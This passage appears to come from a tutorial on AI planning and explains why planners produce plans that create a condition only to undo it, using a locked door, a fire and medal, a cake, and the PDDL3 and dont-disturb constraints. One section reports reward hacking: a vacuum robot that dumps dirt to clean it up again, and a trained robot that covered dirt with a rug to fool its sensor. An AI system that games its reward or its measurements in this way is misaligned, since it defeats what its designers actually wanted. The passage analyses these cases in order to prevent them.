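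The lock action isn't necessary in either world. If the door starts locked, unlocking it is enough, and if it starts unlocked, the robot doesn't have to do anything. Locking the door only ensures that the robot can then unlock it.

Pruning doesn't remove the plan either. Working backward gives

{not locked} → {locked} → {}

The superset rule keeps the empty subgoal because the empty set isn't a superset of {not locked}. The rule missed a useless loop in the coffee example in the same way, but here keeping the empty subgoal is correct, because it is the only one of the three that the robot can be sure of satisfying at the start.

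If lock required "not locked", the last subgoal would be {not locked} again and the rule would discard it. Discarding it would also be right, because the robot would have no safe first action.

### Planning without observation

Planning of this kind is called conformant planning. *Conformant Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* traces it to a 1996 paper by Goldman and Boddy.

*Conformant Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (2011) describes conformant planning as finding a sequence of actions guaranteed to reach the goal from every possible initial state, whatever the uncertain effects of the actions. For problems like the door, where only the initial state is uncertain, *Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width* (2014) more simply defines a conformant plan as one sequence of actions that is a valid classical plan for each possible initial state.

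A conformant planner can keep track of a belief state, which is the set of all states that are possible at a given moment. An action is applicable only if it is applicable in every one of them. This rules out, for example, starting to repair an electrical device that might still have power. The door plan goes through these belief states:

| Step | Possible states |
|---|---|
| Start | {locked} or {} |
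| After lock | {locked} |
| After unlock | {} |

Locking the door leaves only one possible state, and from then on the problem is an ordinary classical one.

Smith and Weld describe this in *Conformant Graphplan* (1998) as forcing facts into known states. It may be hard for a robot to tell whether a work surface is clean, but it can clean the surface anyway. This plan needs no extra step, because cleaning a clean surface is harmless. If cleaning required a dirty surface, the robot would have to dirty it first, just as it has to lock the door.

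Their main example also has a negated goal. One of two packages contains an armed bomb, and dunking that package in a toilet disarms it. Nobody knows which package it is, so the plan for "not armed" is to dunk both, although one of the dunks is unnecessary in each possible world.

Smith and Weld's planner considers each possible world separately, then checks what every chosen action would do in the others. This check matters if dunking a package clogs the toilet, because a clogged toilet can't take another package. Dunking the first package solves the problem in one world, but in the other it blocks the only way to disarm the bomb, so no conformant plan exists.

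Checking a classical plan takes only one simulation. A conformant plan for ten doors, each of which may be locked, has to work from 2¹⁰ = 1,024 initial states. Here one can check the plan separately for each door, but in general even checking a short conformant plan is hard.

### True, false or unknown

Recording each fact as true, false or unknown takes less computation than listing all the possible states. Tuan, Baral and Son define regression for these three-valued states in *Regression with respect to sensing actions and partial states*. With ten facts, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 three-valued states, while the number of possible belief states has 309 digits.

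A three-valued state can record that each package may contain the bomb, but not that exactly one of them does. A planner that uses this method can therefore miss some valid plans. Tuan and colleagues accept this limitation in return for lower complexity.

They write a subgoal as [T, F], where T contains the facts that must be known to be true and F those that must be known to be false. Let pre⁺(a) be the facts that action a requires to be true, and pre⁻(a) those it requires to be false. Regression then gives

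R([T, F], a) = [(T − add(a)) ∪ pre⁺(a), (F − del(a)) ∪ pre⁻(a)]

As before, the action must achieve part of the subgoal and must not undo any of it. A precondition may conflict with the subgoal only if the action changes the conflicting fact. Unlock requires "locked" to be true and the goal requires it to be false, but this conflict is allowed because unlock deletes "locked".

For the door, the goal is [∅, {locked}], where ∅ is the empty set. Regression gives

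R([∅, {locked}], unlock) = [{locked}, ∅]

R([{locked}, ∅], lock) = [∅, ∅]

| Subgoal | What the robot must know | Satisfied at the start? |
|---|---|---|
| [∅, {locked}] | that the door is unlocked | no |
| [{locked}, ∅] | that the door is locked | no |
| [∅, ∅] | nothing | yes |

These are the same subgoals as before in a different notation, but the test for stopping has changed. Under the closed-world assumption, an initial state that doesn't list "locked" satisfies the goal, so a classical planner would stop with the empty plan. That plan fails if the door is locked. In the three-valued version, the missing fact is unknown, so the search continues until it reaches a subgoal that requires no knowledge.

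### Looking first

The agent could instead look at the door to see whether it is locked. Planning with such observations is called contingent or contingency planning, and its plans can branch on what the agent observes. In *Temporal Planning with Incomplete Knowledge and Perceptual Information* (2022), for example, an underwater vehicle checks a valve and closes it only if it is open.

Suppose the robot has an action, look, that reveals whether the door is locked without changing anything. The plan is to look, then unlock the door if it is locked and do nothing if it isn't. Tuan and colleagues can regress through this plan too:

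1. In the branch where the door is locked, regressing the goal through unlock gives [{locked}, ∅].
2. In the other branch there is no action, so the subgoal is still [∅, {locked}].
3. The two subgoals cover both possible results of looking and agree on everything else. Regressing them through look therefore removes "locked", leaving [∅, ∅].

So this plan also works without any initial knowledge, and it never locks an unlocked door.

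Let looking have cost c, locking l and unlocking u, and let q be the probability that the door is locked. Looking first, then unlocking the door only if it is locked, has an average cost of c + qu, while "lock, unlock" always has a cost of l + u. Looking first therefore has the lower average cost if c < l + (1 − q)u. If every action has cost 1 and the door is equally likely to be locked or unlocked, the average cost is 1.5 for looking first and 2 for "lock, unlock".

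Smith and Weld favor looking when observations take little effort and actions take a lot or are dangerous, and conformant planning when observation is difficult or impossible. Observations can also be unreliable. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) deals with robots that interpret images using vision-language models, whose predictions can change drastically from one observation to the next. A robot that replanned after every unexpected observation might never stop replanning. The paper's system instead plans for a set of possible states, and replans when new observations no longer fit that set or an action fails.

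Sometimes a plan has to include looking. In an example from *Answer Set Planning* (2022), a security robot must make sure that a window is locked. It knows that the window isn't open, but not whether it is locked or merely closed. Flipping the lock locks a closed window and unlocks a locked one, so the robot is as uncertain afterward as it was before. No fixed sequence of actions can guarantee that the window ends up locked. The door is easier because the lock action leaves it locked whether or not it was locked before.

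*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) describes planners that assume values for unknown facts, make a classical plan, and replan when an observation contradicts an assumption. If such a planner assumes that the door is unlocked without checking, its plan is empty, so the robot does nothing and never makes an observation that could contradict the assumption. The goal therefore has to require that the robot know the door is unlocked.

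### Letting unlock work on an unlocked door

The modeller could instead remove the precondition from unlock, so that the robot can turn the key whether or not the door is locked. Regression then takes a single step:

R({not locked}, unlock) = {}

If "unlock" doesn't require the door to be locked, the plan is just "unlock", which works whether or not the door is locked. Removing this precondition doesn't change the best plan for "not locked" when the robot has full knowledge, because it would never need to unlock an unlocked door. But a robot that doesn't know whether the door is locked no longer has to lock it first.

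| Model | Plan | Can it lock an unlocked door? |
|---|---|---|
| unlock requires "locked" | lock, unlock | yes |
| the same, but the robot can look | look, then unlock if necessary | no |
| unlock has no preconditions | unlock | no |

The right model depends on how the real lock works. Turning a key toward "open" is harmless if the door is already unlocked. But if one button both locks and unlocks the door, pressing it when the door is unlocked locks it. A model in which unlock always works would lead the robot to press the button anyway and lock the door.

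### When absence no longer means false

Researchers at the University of Washington faced the same kind of uncertainty in the 1990s, when they built softbots, software agents that carried out people's requests using Unix commands and the Internet. No softbot could start with a complete list of files and web pages.

*An Approach to Planning with Incomplete Information* (Etzioni, Hanks and colleagues, 1992) provided UWL, an early language for these agents. UWL distinguishes effects that change the world from effects that only give the agent information about it. Unlocking a door would have the first kind of effect, and looking at it would have the second.

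*Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (Golden, Etzioni and Weld, 1994) uses this distinction in XII, a planner that alternates between planning and acting. XII doesn't make the closed-world assumption. A fact missing from its database is normally unknown, so the database has to list false facts explicitly. An empty database therefore doesn't satisfy "not locked".

XII can't list every false fact, however, because there are infinitely many files that a directory doesn't contain. It therefore also records where its information is complete. After the Unix command `ls -a` lists all the files in a directory, XII can treat any file missing from the list as absent from that directory. Files elsewhere remain unknown. Similarly, if the robot had a complete list of the locked doors in a building and this door wasn't on it, the robot would know it was unlocked.

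These records also prevent unnecessary looking. Golden and colleagues ran the softbot on two sets of Unix problems, with and without them:

| Problems | Steps executed with the records | Steps executed without them |
|---|---|---|
| 22, of which 13 were solvable | 55 | 724 |
| 14, all solvable | 55 | 140 |

Without the records, the softbot also failed to finish nine of the problems within 100 seconds of computing time, though it finished all of them when it had the records.

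### PUCCINI and acting before looking

XII's successor, PUCCINI, uses SADL, a language from Golden and Weld's *Representing Sensing Actions* (1996). Golden's *Leap Before You Look* (1998) explains that a SADL goal to satisfy a condition requires the agent to know, by the end of the plan, that the condition holds. So a plan fails if the robot does nothing and the door merely happens to be unlocked.

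PUCCINI also handles conditional effects, which occur only if their own preconditions hold, though the agent can perform the action either way. In Golden's example, an agent wants to compress a file by compressing everything in a directory called papers. This works only if the file is in that directory. The agent can check that it is, or it can move the file there first. Moving the file, like locking the door, makes a condition true so that the next action will have the desired effect.

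A third possibility is to act first and check afterward, which earlier planners often couldn't do. For example, one Unix command sends a document to the printer, but only a second command can show whether the print job exists. PUCCINI solved all ten sample tasks when it could verify such conditions later or through the same action, but only two when it could do neither. Golden notes that this comparison is somewhat unfair because the action descriptions relied on the new feature.

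For the door, it matters how the modeller writes an unlock action that the robot can always perform. There are two natural versions:

- Unlock always makes "locked" false.
- Unlock makes "locked" false if the door was locked, and otherwise does nothing.

Both versions describe the same behavior, and a planner that considers each possible world separately would find that either one leaves the door unlocked. But PUCCINI marks an effect as unknown if its precondition is unknown when the agent acts. The second version would therefore leave the door's state marked as unknown, and the agent would have to look, which the first version avoids.

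"Lock, unlock" also destroys information about the door's original state. SADL uses the annotation "initially" for goals about how things were when the agent received its task. Golden points out that changing a fact can't achieve such a goal, because it only obscures the original value. After locking and unlocking the door, the robot knows that the door is unlocked now, but can no longer find out whether it was unlocked before. If someone also wants to know that, the robot has to check the door before locking it.

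### Testing "hands-off" on the door

Another SADL annotation, "hands-off", forbids the agent from changing a given fact. PUCCINI enforces it by protecting the fact from the start of the plan, so any action that might change it counts as a threat.

Adding hands-off for "locked" to the door goal blocks the detour, because lock might change the fact. But it also blocks unlock, which changes the fact whenever it works. The results are:

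| Goal and abilities | If the door is unlocked | If the door is locked |
|---|---|---|
| "not locked", can't look | lock, unlock | lock, unlock |
| "not locked", can look | look | look, unlock |
| "not locked" with hands-off, can't look | no plan | no plan |
| "not locked" with hands-off, can look | look | no plan |

In the third row, there is no plan even if the door is already unlocked, because the robot has no permitted way to find out. In the last row, the robot can confirm that an unlocked door is unlocked, but it can't unlock a locked one.

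A person who asks for the door to be unlocked would probably mind only if the robot changed "locked" from false to true. A constraint against changes in that direction, such as the dont-disturb constraints discussed later, could allow the robot to look and then unlock a locked door. It wouldn't help a robot that can't look, because every plan available to that robot starts by locking a door that may be unlocked.

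## Fire and medal: when the undoing itself is wanted

The planner needed a detour in the floor example because the file was missing a line, and in the door example because it lacked knowledge. Even a planner with a correct model and complete knowledge can need a detour if the goal includes something that only the undoing action provides.

Suppose the fire department gives a medal to anyone who puts out a fire. The modeller adds the medal to the effects of extinguish and to the goal:

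```
(:action extinguish
  :precondition (and (fire) (water))
  :effect (and (not (fire)) (medal)))

(:goal (and (not (fire)) (medal)))
```

Ignite stays the same. At the start the agent has water and matches, and there is no fire. Working backward takes two steps:

R({not fire, medal}, extinguish) = {fire, water}

R({fire, water}, ignite) = {water, matches, not fire}

The initial state satisfies the last subgoal, and the plan runs like this:

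| Step | State |
|---|---|
| Start | {water, matches} |
| After ignite | {fire, water, matches} |
| After extinguish | {water, matches, medal} |

These are the same subgoals as in the original fire example, but the planner can no longer stop before the first action, because the agent has no medal yet. The superset rule doesn't help either, because the last subgoal contains "not fire" but not "medal", so it isn't a superset of the goal.

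No shorter plan exists, because Ignite is the only action that can run first, and on its own it leaves a fire and no medal. Action Elimination keeps both actions, since the agent can earn the medal only by extinguishing a fire, and there is no fire until it ignites one. As with the spill, raising the cost of an unavoidable action doesn't change the plan.

The "not fire" part of the goal doesn't affect the result, because regression from {medal} alone gives the same two subgoals and the same plan. A homeowner who adds "not fire" as a precaution only requires the fire to be out at the end, which it would have been anyway.

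### The same plan with a cake

*Classical Planning* (2010), a chapter of a standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, includes a small problem about having a cake and eating it too. The agent starts with a cake and must end up both having a cake and having eaten one. Eating requires a cake and uses it up, and baking requires that the agent have none. The solution is to eat the cake and bake another.

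Now let the agent start without a cake, and let the goal be that someone has eaten cake and none is left over:

R({not cake, eaten}, eat) = {cake}

R({cake}, bake) = {not cake}

The plan is to bake a cake and eat it. This plan also makes a condition true and then undoes it, but most people would do the same.

The fire problem mentions water and matches, but both are there from the start and no action changes them, so one can leave them out. The two problems then match completely:

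| Fire problem | Cake problem |
|---|---|
| fire | cake |
| medal | eaten |
| ignite | bake |
| extinguish | eat |

Replacing each name on the left with the one on the right turns one file into the other. A planner gets no information from the names, so any test based only on the initial state, the actions and the goal must give the same answer for both. A test that rejects "ignite, extinguish" also rejects "bake, eat". This is true of all the pruning rules, plan-cleaning programs and validators described so far.

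The same is true of planning graphs, which *Classical Planning* explains using its cake problem. Each level of a planning graph lists the facts that might be true after that many steps, and a fact never first appears later than the earliest step at which it can be true. "Eaten" first appears at level 2 because the agent needs a cake before it can eat one, so no one-step plan can work. "Medal" first appears at level 2 for the same reason.

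Neither goal contains the information that distinguishes the two plans. A fire does harm while it burns, unlike a cake on the table. People also eat cake for its own sake, while a medal for firefighting is supposed to show that someone prevented damage. In this model, a fire leaves no trace once it is out. If the modeller had included scorched walls as a lasting effect of ignite, the goal could require that the walls not be scorched, and the medal plan would fail.

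### Goals about states and goals about events

Putting out a fire is an event, and a state with no fire does not show that this event happened unless some fact records it. In the medal problem, that fact is "medal". It is false at the start, only extinguish adds it, and nothing deletes it. In the cake problem, "eaten" likewise records that the agent ate the cake.

Erol, Hendler and Nau (1994) draw a similar distinction in *Semantics for Hierarchical Task-Network Planning*. In this kind of planning, the user can specify tasks to carry out and methods for breaking each task into smaller ones. Buying a house achieves the goal of having one, but it doesn't accomplish the task of building one. They also note that a round trip to New York is hard to express as a single goal, because the traveler starts and ends in the same place. Lighting a fire and putting it out is a similar round trip, and without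 the medal the final state would be the same as the initial one.

A condition on the intermediate states, such as requiring a fire at some point and none at the end, can't replace the extra fact, because it doesn't specify how the fire ended. Suppose the model also has an action called burn-out, in which the agent stands by until the fire has used up its fuel. Burn-out requires a fire and deletes it, but doesn't earn a medal. If "medal" isn't in the model, extinguish and burn-out both lead from {fire, water} to {water}, so no condition on states can distinguish between the two actions.

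Bonassi, Gerevini and Scala (2022), in *Planning with Qualitative Action-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL*, use the same kind of example to show that some requirements have to name actions. PDDL3, which introduced conditions on intermediate states, focuses on states rather than actions. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) also notes that PDDL can't directly require a plan to include or exclude an action. *Polyscene* (2026), which uses planning to generate scenarios, had to go beyond PDDL3 for this reason.

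Bonassi and colleagues let the user require, for instance, that a plan include extinguish at some point. Their program translates this requirement into ordinary planning by creating a new fact that is false at the start, making extinguish add it, and including it in the goal. The medal works the same way. So even if no one offers a reward, when the user requires extinguish and there is no fire, the planner has to light one.

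One fact can record only that an event happened at least once, so a planner gains nothing by lighting a second fire to earn the same medal. If a score counts events, the planner can keep raising it by lighting more fires.

### A vacuum cleaner that makes its own dirt

The best-known example of such a score is about a vacuum cleaner. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Artificial Intelligence*, warn that if success means the amount of dirt cleaned up, a clever agent will bring in a load of dirt every morning and quickly clean it up. In a later version, in *Intelligent Agents*, the agent dumps the dirt it has collected back on the floor and cleans it up again, so it doesn't have to bring any in.

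*Intelligent Agents* recommends scoring an agent on the results you want in the environment, rather than on how you expect it to behave. For example, the agent could earn a point for each clean square at each time step, perhaps with a penalty for electricity and noise.

Suppose a robot has some dirt in its bag and is standing on a single clean square, with eight time steps to go:

| Behavior | Times it collects dirt | Steps after which the floor is clean | Clean at the end? |
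|---|---|---|---|
| do nothing | 0 | 8 | yes |
| dump the dirt and collect it, four times | 4 | 4 | yes |

Dumping scores best when we count collections, but doing nothing does when we count clean steps. The last column shows that the ordinary planning goal "the floor is clean" is weaker than the score *Intelligent Agents* recommends. The goal doesn't reward dumping, but it still allows it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same gap in tests of AI agents that check only the final state and leave the intermediate steps unconstrained.

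A small change in how a program counts dirt can determine whether a robot gains by dumping it and collecting it again. In *The Vacuum World*, course code hosted by the University of Washington, the description of the score lists 100 points for each piece of dirt vacuumed up, but the code counts the pieces inside the robot when it computes the score. Dumping a piece and collecting it again therefore gains nothing, and the robot loses a point for every step. Bringing in new dirt, as in the 1995 version, would still raise the score.

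Another option is to charge as much for making a mess as one pays for cleaning it up. Let φ(s) be a score for the state s. For a step from s to s′, the agent receives

γφ(s′) − φ(s)

where γ is a factor that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 1, and φ is 1 for a clean floor and 0 for a dirty one, collecting dirt earns one point and dumping it costs one, so the loop earns nothing. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, uses payments of this form to speed up a robot's training, citing a 1999 proof by Ng and colleagues that they never change which behavior is best.

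Scoring the state also has a weakness, because someone has to measure the state. Russell and Norvig concede that it is harder to determine how clean a floor is than to weigh the dirt. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes how both kinds of score can fail. A robot rewarded for cleaning up messes may make more of them, and one rewarded for not seeing any messes may close its eyes.

Osei's main experiment produced the second kind of failure. A simulated robot moved around a grid with four dirty cells and a bin. It could carry dirt to the bin or cover it with a rug, and the sensor that determined its reward didn't count covered cells as dirty. After training, the robot covered two of the cells and took nothing to the bin. Osei then penalized covering dirt or failing to deliver it, and mixed demonstrations of proper disposal into the training. The new robot covered nothing and delivered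 two of the four loads. Osei trained and tested both robots on a single layout, so the experiment doesn't show how they would do on others.

Osei measured true success by counting deliveries to the bin, which is an event score. It is safe here because no action puts dirt on the floor, so the robot can never deliver more than the four loads there at the start. Similarly, the medal would be harmless in a model without ignite or any other way to start a fire. An event score can lead to make-then-undo plans only if the agent can recreate the condition it gets credit for removing.

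### What each repair loses

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers. In some, the reward didn't match the task the developers had in mind, and in others the system broke a constraint they had taken for granted. The medal plan fits both, because a medal is a poor measure of fire safety and nobody wrote down that the agent shouldn't start fires. The modeller could therefore change the medal or add the missing ban.

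The three obvious repairs are to drop the medal, to award it only for a fire that was burning at the start, and to forbid new fires. To test them, suppose the available actions include burn-out and cook, which requires a fire and produces a meal. The goal always includes "not fire", and it includes "medal" unless the repair drops it. On the camping trip, it also includes the meal.

| Situation | Desired plan | Medal dropped | Medal only for original fires | New fires forbidden |
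|---|---|---|---|---|
| The house is on fire | extinguish | extinguish or burn-out | extinguish | extinguish |
| There is no fire, and nobody wants one | do nothing | do nothing | no plan | no plan |
| A crew needs to practice on a real fire | ignite, extinguish | do nothing | no plan | no plan |
| Campers must cook, then put out their campfire | ignite, cook, extinguish | ignite, cook, then extinguish or burn-out | no plan | no plan |

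The entries under "medal dropped" are the shortest plans. Without any repair, the planner returns the desired plan in every row except the second, where it plans to light a fire for the medal. All three repairs prevent that, but they also change other rows.

Dropping the medal from the goal is the simplest repair, and it is the right one if nobody cares how the fire ends. Otherwise, it removes useful information from the goal. In the first row, letting the house burn down then counts as a solution, and that plan is as short as putting the fire out. In the cake problem, dropping "eaten" leaves the goal "not cake", which is already true at the start, so the empty plan solves it.

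To award the medal only for original fires, the modeller can add a fact called original to the initial state if there is a fire. Extinguish then adds "medal" only if "original" is true, and ignite deletes "original". Without that deletion, the agent could let the first fire burn out, light another and earn the medal for that one. Working backward from the goal now gives

{not fire, medal} → {fire, water, original}

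No action adds "original", and the regression rule rejects ignite because it deletes "original". The initial state therefore has to contain the fire already.

Under this repair, the crew gets no credit for a practice fire, and the campers get none for putting out a fire they had good reason to light. The repair also depends on when planning starts. If the campers make a new plan while their campfire is burning, the new initial state lists it as an original fire, and they can earn the medal.

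Task-based planning offers a less strict version. Erol and colleagues describe filter conditions, which a planner checks but doesn't try to make true. In their example, one way to get to New York is to drive, which requires a driver's license. A planner could add driving lessons to the plan, but a user who finds that unacceptable can make the license a filter condition. The planner then considers driving only if the agent already has a license at that point. If "fire" is a filter condition for earning the medal, the planner can't add a fire just for that purpose, but a campfire lit for cooking would count. The crew would still have no way to practice unless the user made lighting a fire a separate task. If the campers can cook on either a campfire or an electric stove, the planner also has a loophole, because it may choose the campfire to make the medal possible.

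The second row has "no plan" entries because the medal is compulsory. If the medal is a soft goal instead, the planner can do nothing and forgo the reward under either of the last two repairs. Making the medal optional isn't enough by itself, because an optimal planner still lights a fire whenever r > i + e, where r is the reward for the medal and i and e are the action costs of lighting the fire and putting it out.

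The modeller can prevent this by setting i at least as high as r, as long as e is positive. The campers can still cook, and the crew can still practice if their goal makes the medal compulsory. This repair doesn't make any plan invalid, unlike restricting the medal to original fires or forbidding new ones. But it only changes which plans are optimal, so a satisficing planner may still light the fire.

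Forbidding new fires guarantees that the agent won't light one, whatever its reason for wanting a fire. PDDL can express this ban as a condition on the whole plan. Of the three repairs, however, it rules out the largest number of legitimate plans. Campers whose only goals are to have a meal and no fire at the end can't cook over a campfire, although they could under the other two repairs. The equivalent ban on new cakes would forbid baking. A modeller can make an exception for fires in a fire pit, but then the agent can light one there to earn its medal.

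## Forbidding a condition throughout the plan

A ban on new fires has to cover every state in the plan, but an ordinary PDDL goal covers only the last one. PDDL3, the version of the language written for the fifth International Planning Competition, closes this gap. Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, describe its trajectory constraints, which are conditions on the whole sequence of states that a plan passes through. A homeowner who never wants a fire can write:

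```
(:constraints (always (not (fire))))
(:goal (not (fire)))
```

The second line still applies only to the last state.

### Always, at-most-once and sometime-before

Suppose a plan passes through the states s₀, …, sₙ, where s₀ is the initial state, and let φ and ψ be any conditions on a single state. Leaving out those that involve numbers, PDDL3 has these constraints:

| Constraint | Holds if |
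|---|---|
| always φ | φ is true in every state |
| at-most-once φ | the states where φ is true, if any, form one unbroken stretch |
| sometime-before φ ψ | for every state where φ is true, ψ is true in some earlier state |
| sometime φ | φ is true in at least one state |
| sometime-after φ ψ | for every state where φ is true, ψ is true in that state or a later one |

At-most-once counts the unbroken stretches during which a condition holds, so a fire that burns for ten steps counts once. If the agent puts it out and lights another, the count is two.

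A sometime-before constraint can allow a fire only if another condition held earlier. With `(sometime-before (fire) (permit))`, the agent must have held a permit before any fire starts, though it may have lost the permit since. If a fire is already burning in the initial state, the constraint fails whatever the agent does, because there is no earlier state. The constraint `(sometime-before (fire) (fire))` is equivalent to "always no fire", because the first state with a fire has no fire before it.

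Constraints can go next to the goal in the problem file, or in the domain file, where they apply to every problem. Gerevini and Long suggest the domain file for safety conditions and legal rules, which every plan must respect even though they don't describe what is physically possible. But putting a safety condition such as "always no fire" in the domain file of a firefighting domain would make every problem that starts with a fire unsolvable.

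### How TCORE turns a ban into preconditions

Many planners don't support trajectory constraints, but a preprocessor can compile them away, much as it can translate "not p" into a positive fact. *On Planning with Qualitative State-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL3 by Compiling them Away* (Bonassi, Gerevini and colleagues, 2021) presents TCORE, a compiler that does this using regression.

TCORE regresses the violation of a constraint, rather than a goal, to find the circumstances in which an action would break the constraint. It then adds the negation of those circumstances to the action's preconditions, so the agent can't take the action in them.

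TCORE's version of regression ignores an action's preconditions, since the action already has them, and looks only at its effects. To regress a fact f through an action a, it replaces f with

Γ(f, a) ∨ (f ∧ ¬Γ(¬f, a))

where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". Γ(f, a) is the condition under which a adds f, and Γ(¬f, a) is the condition under which a deletes it. In words, f is true after the action if the action adds it, or if f was already true and the action doesn't delete it. If an action always has the effect, the condition is simply "true", and if it never does, the condition is "false".

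For "always no fire", the constraint is broken when there is a fire, so TCORE regresses "fire" through each action:

R(fire, ignite) = true ∨ (fire ∧ ¬false) = true

R(fire, extinguish) = false ∨ (fire ∧ ¬true) = false

Ignite always breaks the constraint. Its new precondition is "not true", which no state satisfies, so the agent can never ignite anything. Extinguish never breaks the constraint, and its new precondition, "not false", is always satisfied. For an action that doesn't affect fire, such as walking, regression returns "fire" unchanged. TCORE then adds no precondition, because the constraint already held before the action.

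TCORE also checks the initial state. If a fire is already burning, every plan breaks the constraint before its first action, so TCORE reports that the problem is unsolvable. If there is no fire, the agent can't start one in order to put it out. Extinguish is therefore useless under this constraint, even though its definition hasn't changed.

The method bans an outcome, not a particular action. Suppose striking a match starts a fire only if there is gas in the room. Regression then gives

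R(fire, strike) = gas ∨ fire

and the new precondition is "no gas and no fire". The agent may still strike matches in a room without gas.

### Remembering an earlier fire

The current state isn't enough to check at-most-once, because a state without a fire looks the same whether or not there was one earlier. TCORE therefore adds a fact, seen-fire, which starts true if there is a fire in the initial state and otherwise becomes true when ignite is applied. An action breaks the constraint if it would start a fire when there is none now but there was one before. Ignite already requires that there be no fire, so its extra precondition simplifies to "not seen-fire".

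If there is no fire at the start, the agent can therefore light one and put it out, but only once. If there is already a fire at the start, it counts as the one fire allowed, so the agent can put it out but can't light another.

TCORE handles the permit rule similarly. It adds a fact that records whether the agent has ever held a permit, and makes that fact a precondition of ignite.

Blocking an action is the right response for these three kinds of constraint because once a plan has broken one, no later action can repair it. The two remaining kinds, sometime and sometime-after, can still come true later, so TCORE adds a fact to the goal that records whether they have. For example, `(sometime (fire))` with the goal "not fire" forces the agent to light a fire if there isn't one and then get rid of it. A crew that needs to practice putting out fires could use this, although it would also allow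 them to let the fire burn out by itself.

Bonassi and colleagues state that the translated problem has a solution exactly when the original does.

### Don't disturb, and restore

Twelve years before the PDDL3 paper, Weld and Etzioni (1994), two of the researchers behind the Washington softbots, proposed different constraints for the same kind of problem. Their paper, *The First Law of Robotics*, is named after Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not harm a human being. It gives the example of a softbot that is asked to reduce disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable files.

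Their two constraints both compare later states with the initial one:

- **dont-disturb(C):** if C is true in s₀, then C is true after every action.
- **restore(C):** if C is true in s₀, then C is true in sₙ, unless the goal requires C to be false.

If C contains a variable, such as a file name, the constraint applies to each object separately. So a rule against making private files readable protects every private file that is unreadable at the start, but doesn't apply to one that someone else had already made readable.

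Weld and Etzioni give dont-disturb priority over the user's orders, so the softbot must refuse to free up disk space if it can do so only by deleting protected files. A direct order overrides restore, because restore is about tidiness.

When a planner considers an action whose effect would break a dont-disturb constraint, it has four options. For the rule "every file either exists or has a copy on tape", and an action that deletes a paper the user is writing, they are as follows:

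| Option | What it means | For deleting the paper |
|---|---|---|
| disavow | the effect was already true at the start, so allow the action | no, because the paper exists |
| confront | the effect is conditional, so make its condition false | no, because deletion is unconditional |
| evade | make another part of the rule true | yes, by copying the paper to tape first |
| refuse | don't use the action | yes |

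Under dont-disturb("not fire"), the planner must refuse ignite if there is no fire at the start, as it must under "always no fire". It can't disavow the effect in that case, and it can't confront it because ignite always causes a fire and the rule has no other part that could be true instead. If there is a fire at the start, the planner can disavow the effect and use ignite freely.

That last result is surprising because Weld and Etzioni informally explain the constraint as a ban on actions that make C false, and relighting a fire that the agent has just put out makes "not fire" false. The disavow option follows their formal definition, which allows the relighting because it protects C only if C was true at the start.

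One of their examples, dont-disturb(P and not P), has a similar mismatch. They present it as a way to forbid any change to P, but under the literal definition it forbids nothing, because no initial state satisfies a contradiction. Two separate constraints, one for P and one for "not P", do forbid every change, as "hands-off" did for the locked door. Applied to fire, they would stop the agent from putting one out as well as from starting one.

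Comparing with the initial state ensures that any set of dont-disturb constraints is consistent, because an agent that does nothing satisfies them all. By contrast, "always fire" and "always not fire" can't both hold, and "always not fire" can fail before the agent acts.

It also means that the agent has to know the initial state, as Weld and Etzioni assume it does. A robot that doesn't know whether its door is locked can't infer "not locked" at the start. If it applied the definition to what it knows, dont-disturb("not locked") would restrict nothing, and the robot could lock the door first. To protect a door that may be unlocked, the planner has to check the constraint separately in each possible world.

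### A tidy plan is often a make-then-undo plan

The plan to light a fire and put it out satisfies restore, because restore doesn't constrain the states in between. Restore often produces plans of this kind. Suppose a file is compressed, the user wants to print it, and the agent must restore compression. The plan is to uncompress the file, print it and compress it again. Nobody would want the planner to avoid this plan, even though it makes "uncompressed" true and then false.

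Restore("not fire") adds nothing when the goal is already "not fire", but it requires campers whose only goal is a meal to put out their campfire afterward if the planner can find a way.

Weld and Etzioni's planner first finds a plan for the user's goal and then adds cleanup goals for whatever the plan has disturbed. If it can't achieve a cleanup goal, it drops it and goes on to the next. This can leave a mess that a different plan would have avoided. For example, if the campers could cook on either a campfire or an electric stove and had no water, the planner might choose the campfire, find no way to put it out, and leave it burning. Going back to try other plans would solve this, but the planner might have to search through all of them. Weld and Etzioni say the problem didn't arise in the cases they investigated, partly because most actions in such settings are reversible.

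### Five formulations from two starting points

The differences are easiest to see on specific plans. Suppose the agent has water and matches, its only actions are ignite and extinguish, and every version includes the final goal "not fire". The table shows which plans are valid:

| Version | No fire at start: do nothing | No fire at start: ignite, extinguish | Fire at start: extinguish | Fire at start: extinguish, ignite, extinguish |
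|---|---|---|---|---|
| final goal only | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| always not fire | yes | no | no | no |
| at-most-once fire | yes | yes | yes | no |
| dont-disturb(not fire) | yes | no | yes | yes |
| restore(not fire) | yes | yes | yes | yes |

No row gives the answers a homeowner would want, which are "yes, no, yes, no". "Always" rules out every plan if the house is already on fire, which is when the homeowner most needs one. At-most-once lets a plan start one fire and put it out if there is no fire at the start, but if there is one, it prevents the fire from coming back. Dont-disturb prevents a plan from starting a fire if there is none at the start, but allows an existing fire to come back after it is put out.

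Using dont-disturb and at-most-once together would give the right answers. PDDL3 can also do it with one constraint, by applying at-most-once to the *absence* of fire:

```
(:constraints (at-most-once (not (fire))))
(:goal (not (fire)))
```

The final goal requires the plan to end without a fire, and the constraint requires the fire-free states to form a single stretch. Together they mean that once there is no fire, there is never one again. If there is no fire at the start, the agent can't light one, because it would have to put it out, and that would begin a second fire-free stretch. If there is a fire at the start, the agent can put it out but can't relight it. This is the ban on new fires that the medal problem needed, and it matches Weld and Etzioni's informal description of dont-disturb.

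The final goal is essential here. Without it, the agent could light a fire and leave it burning, which gives only one fire-free stretch.

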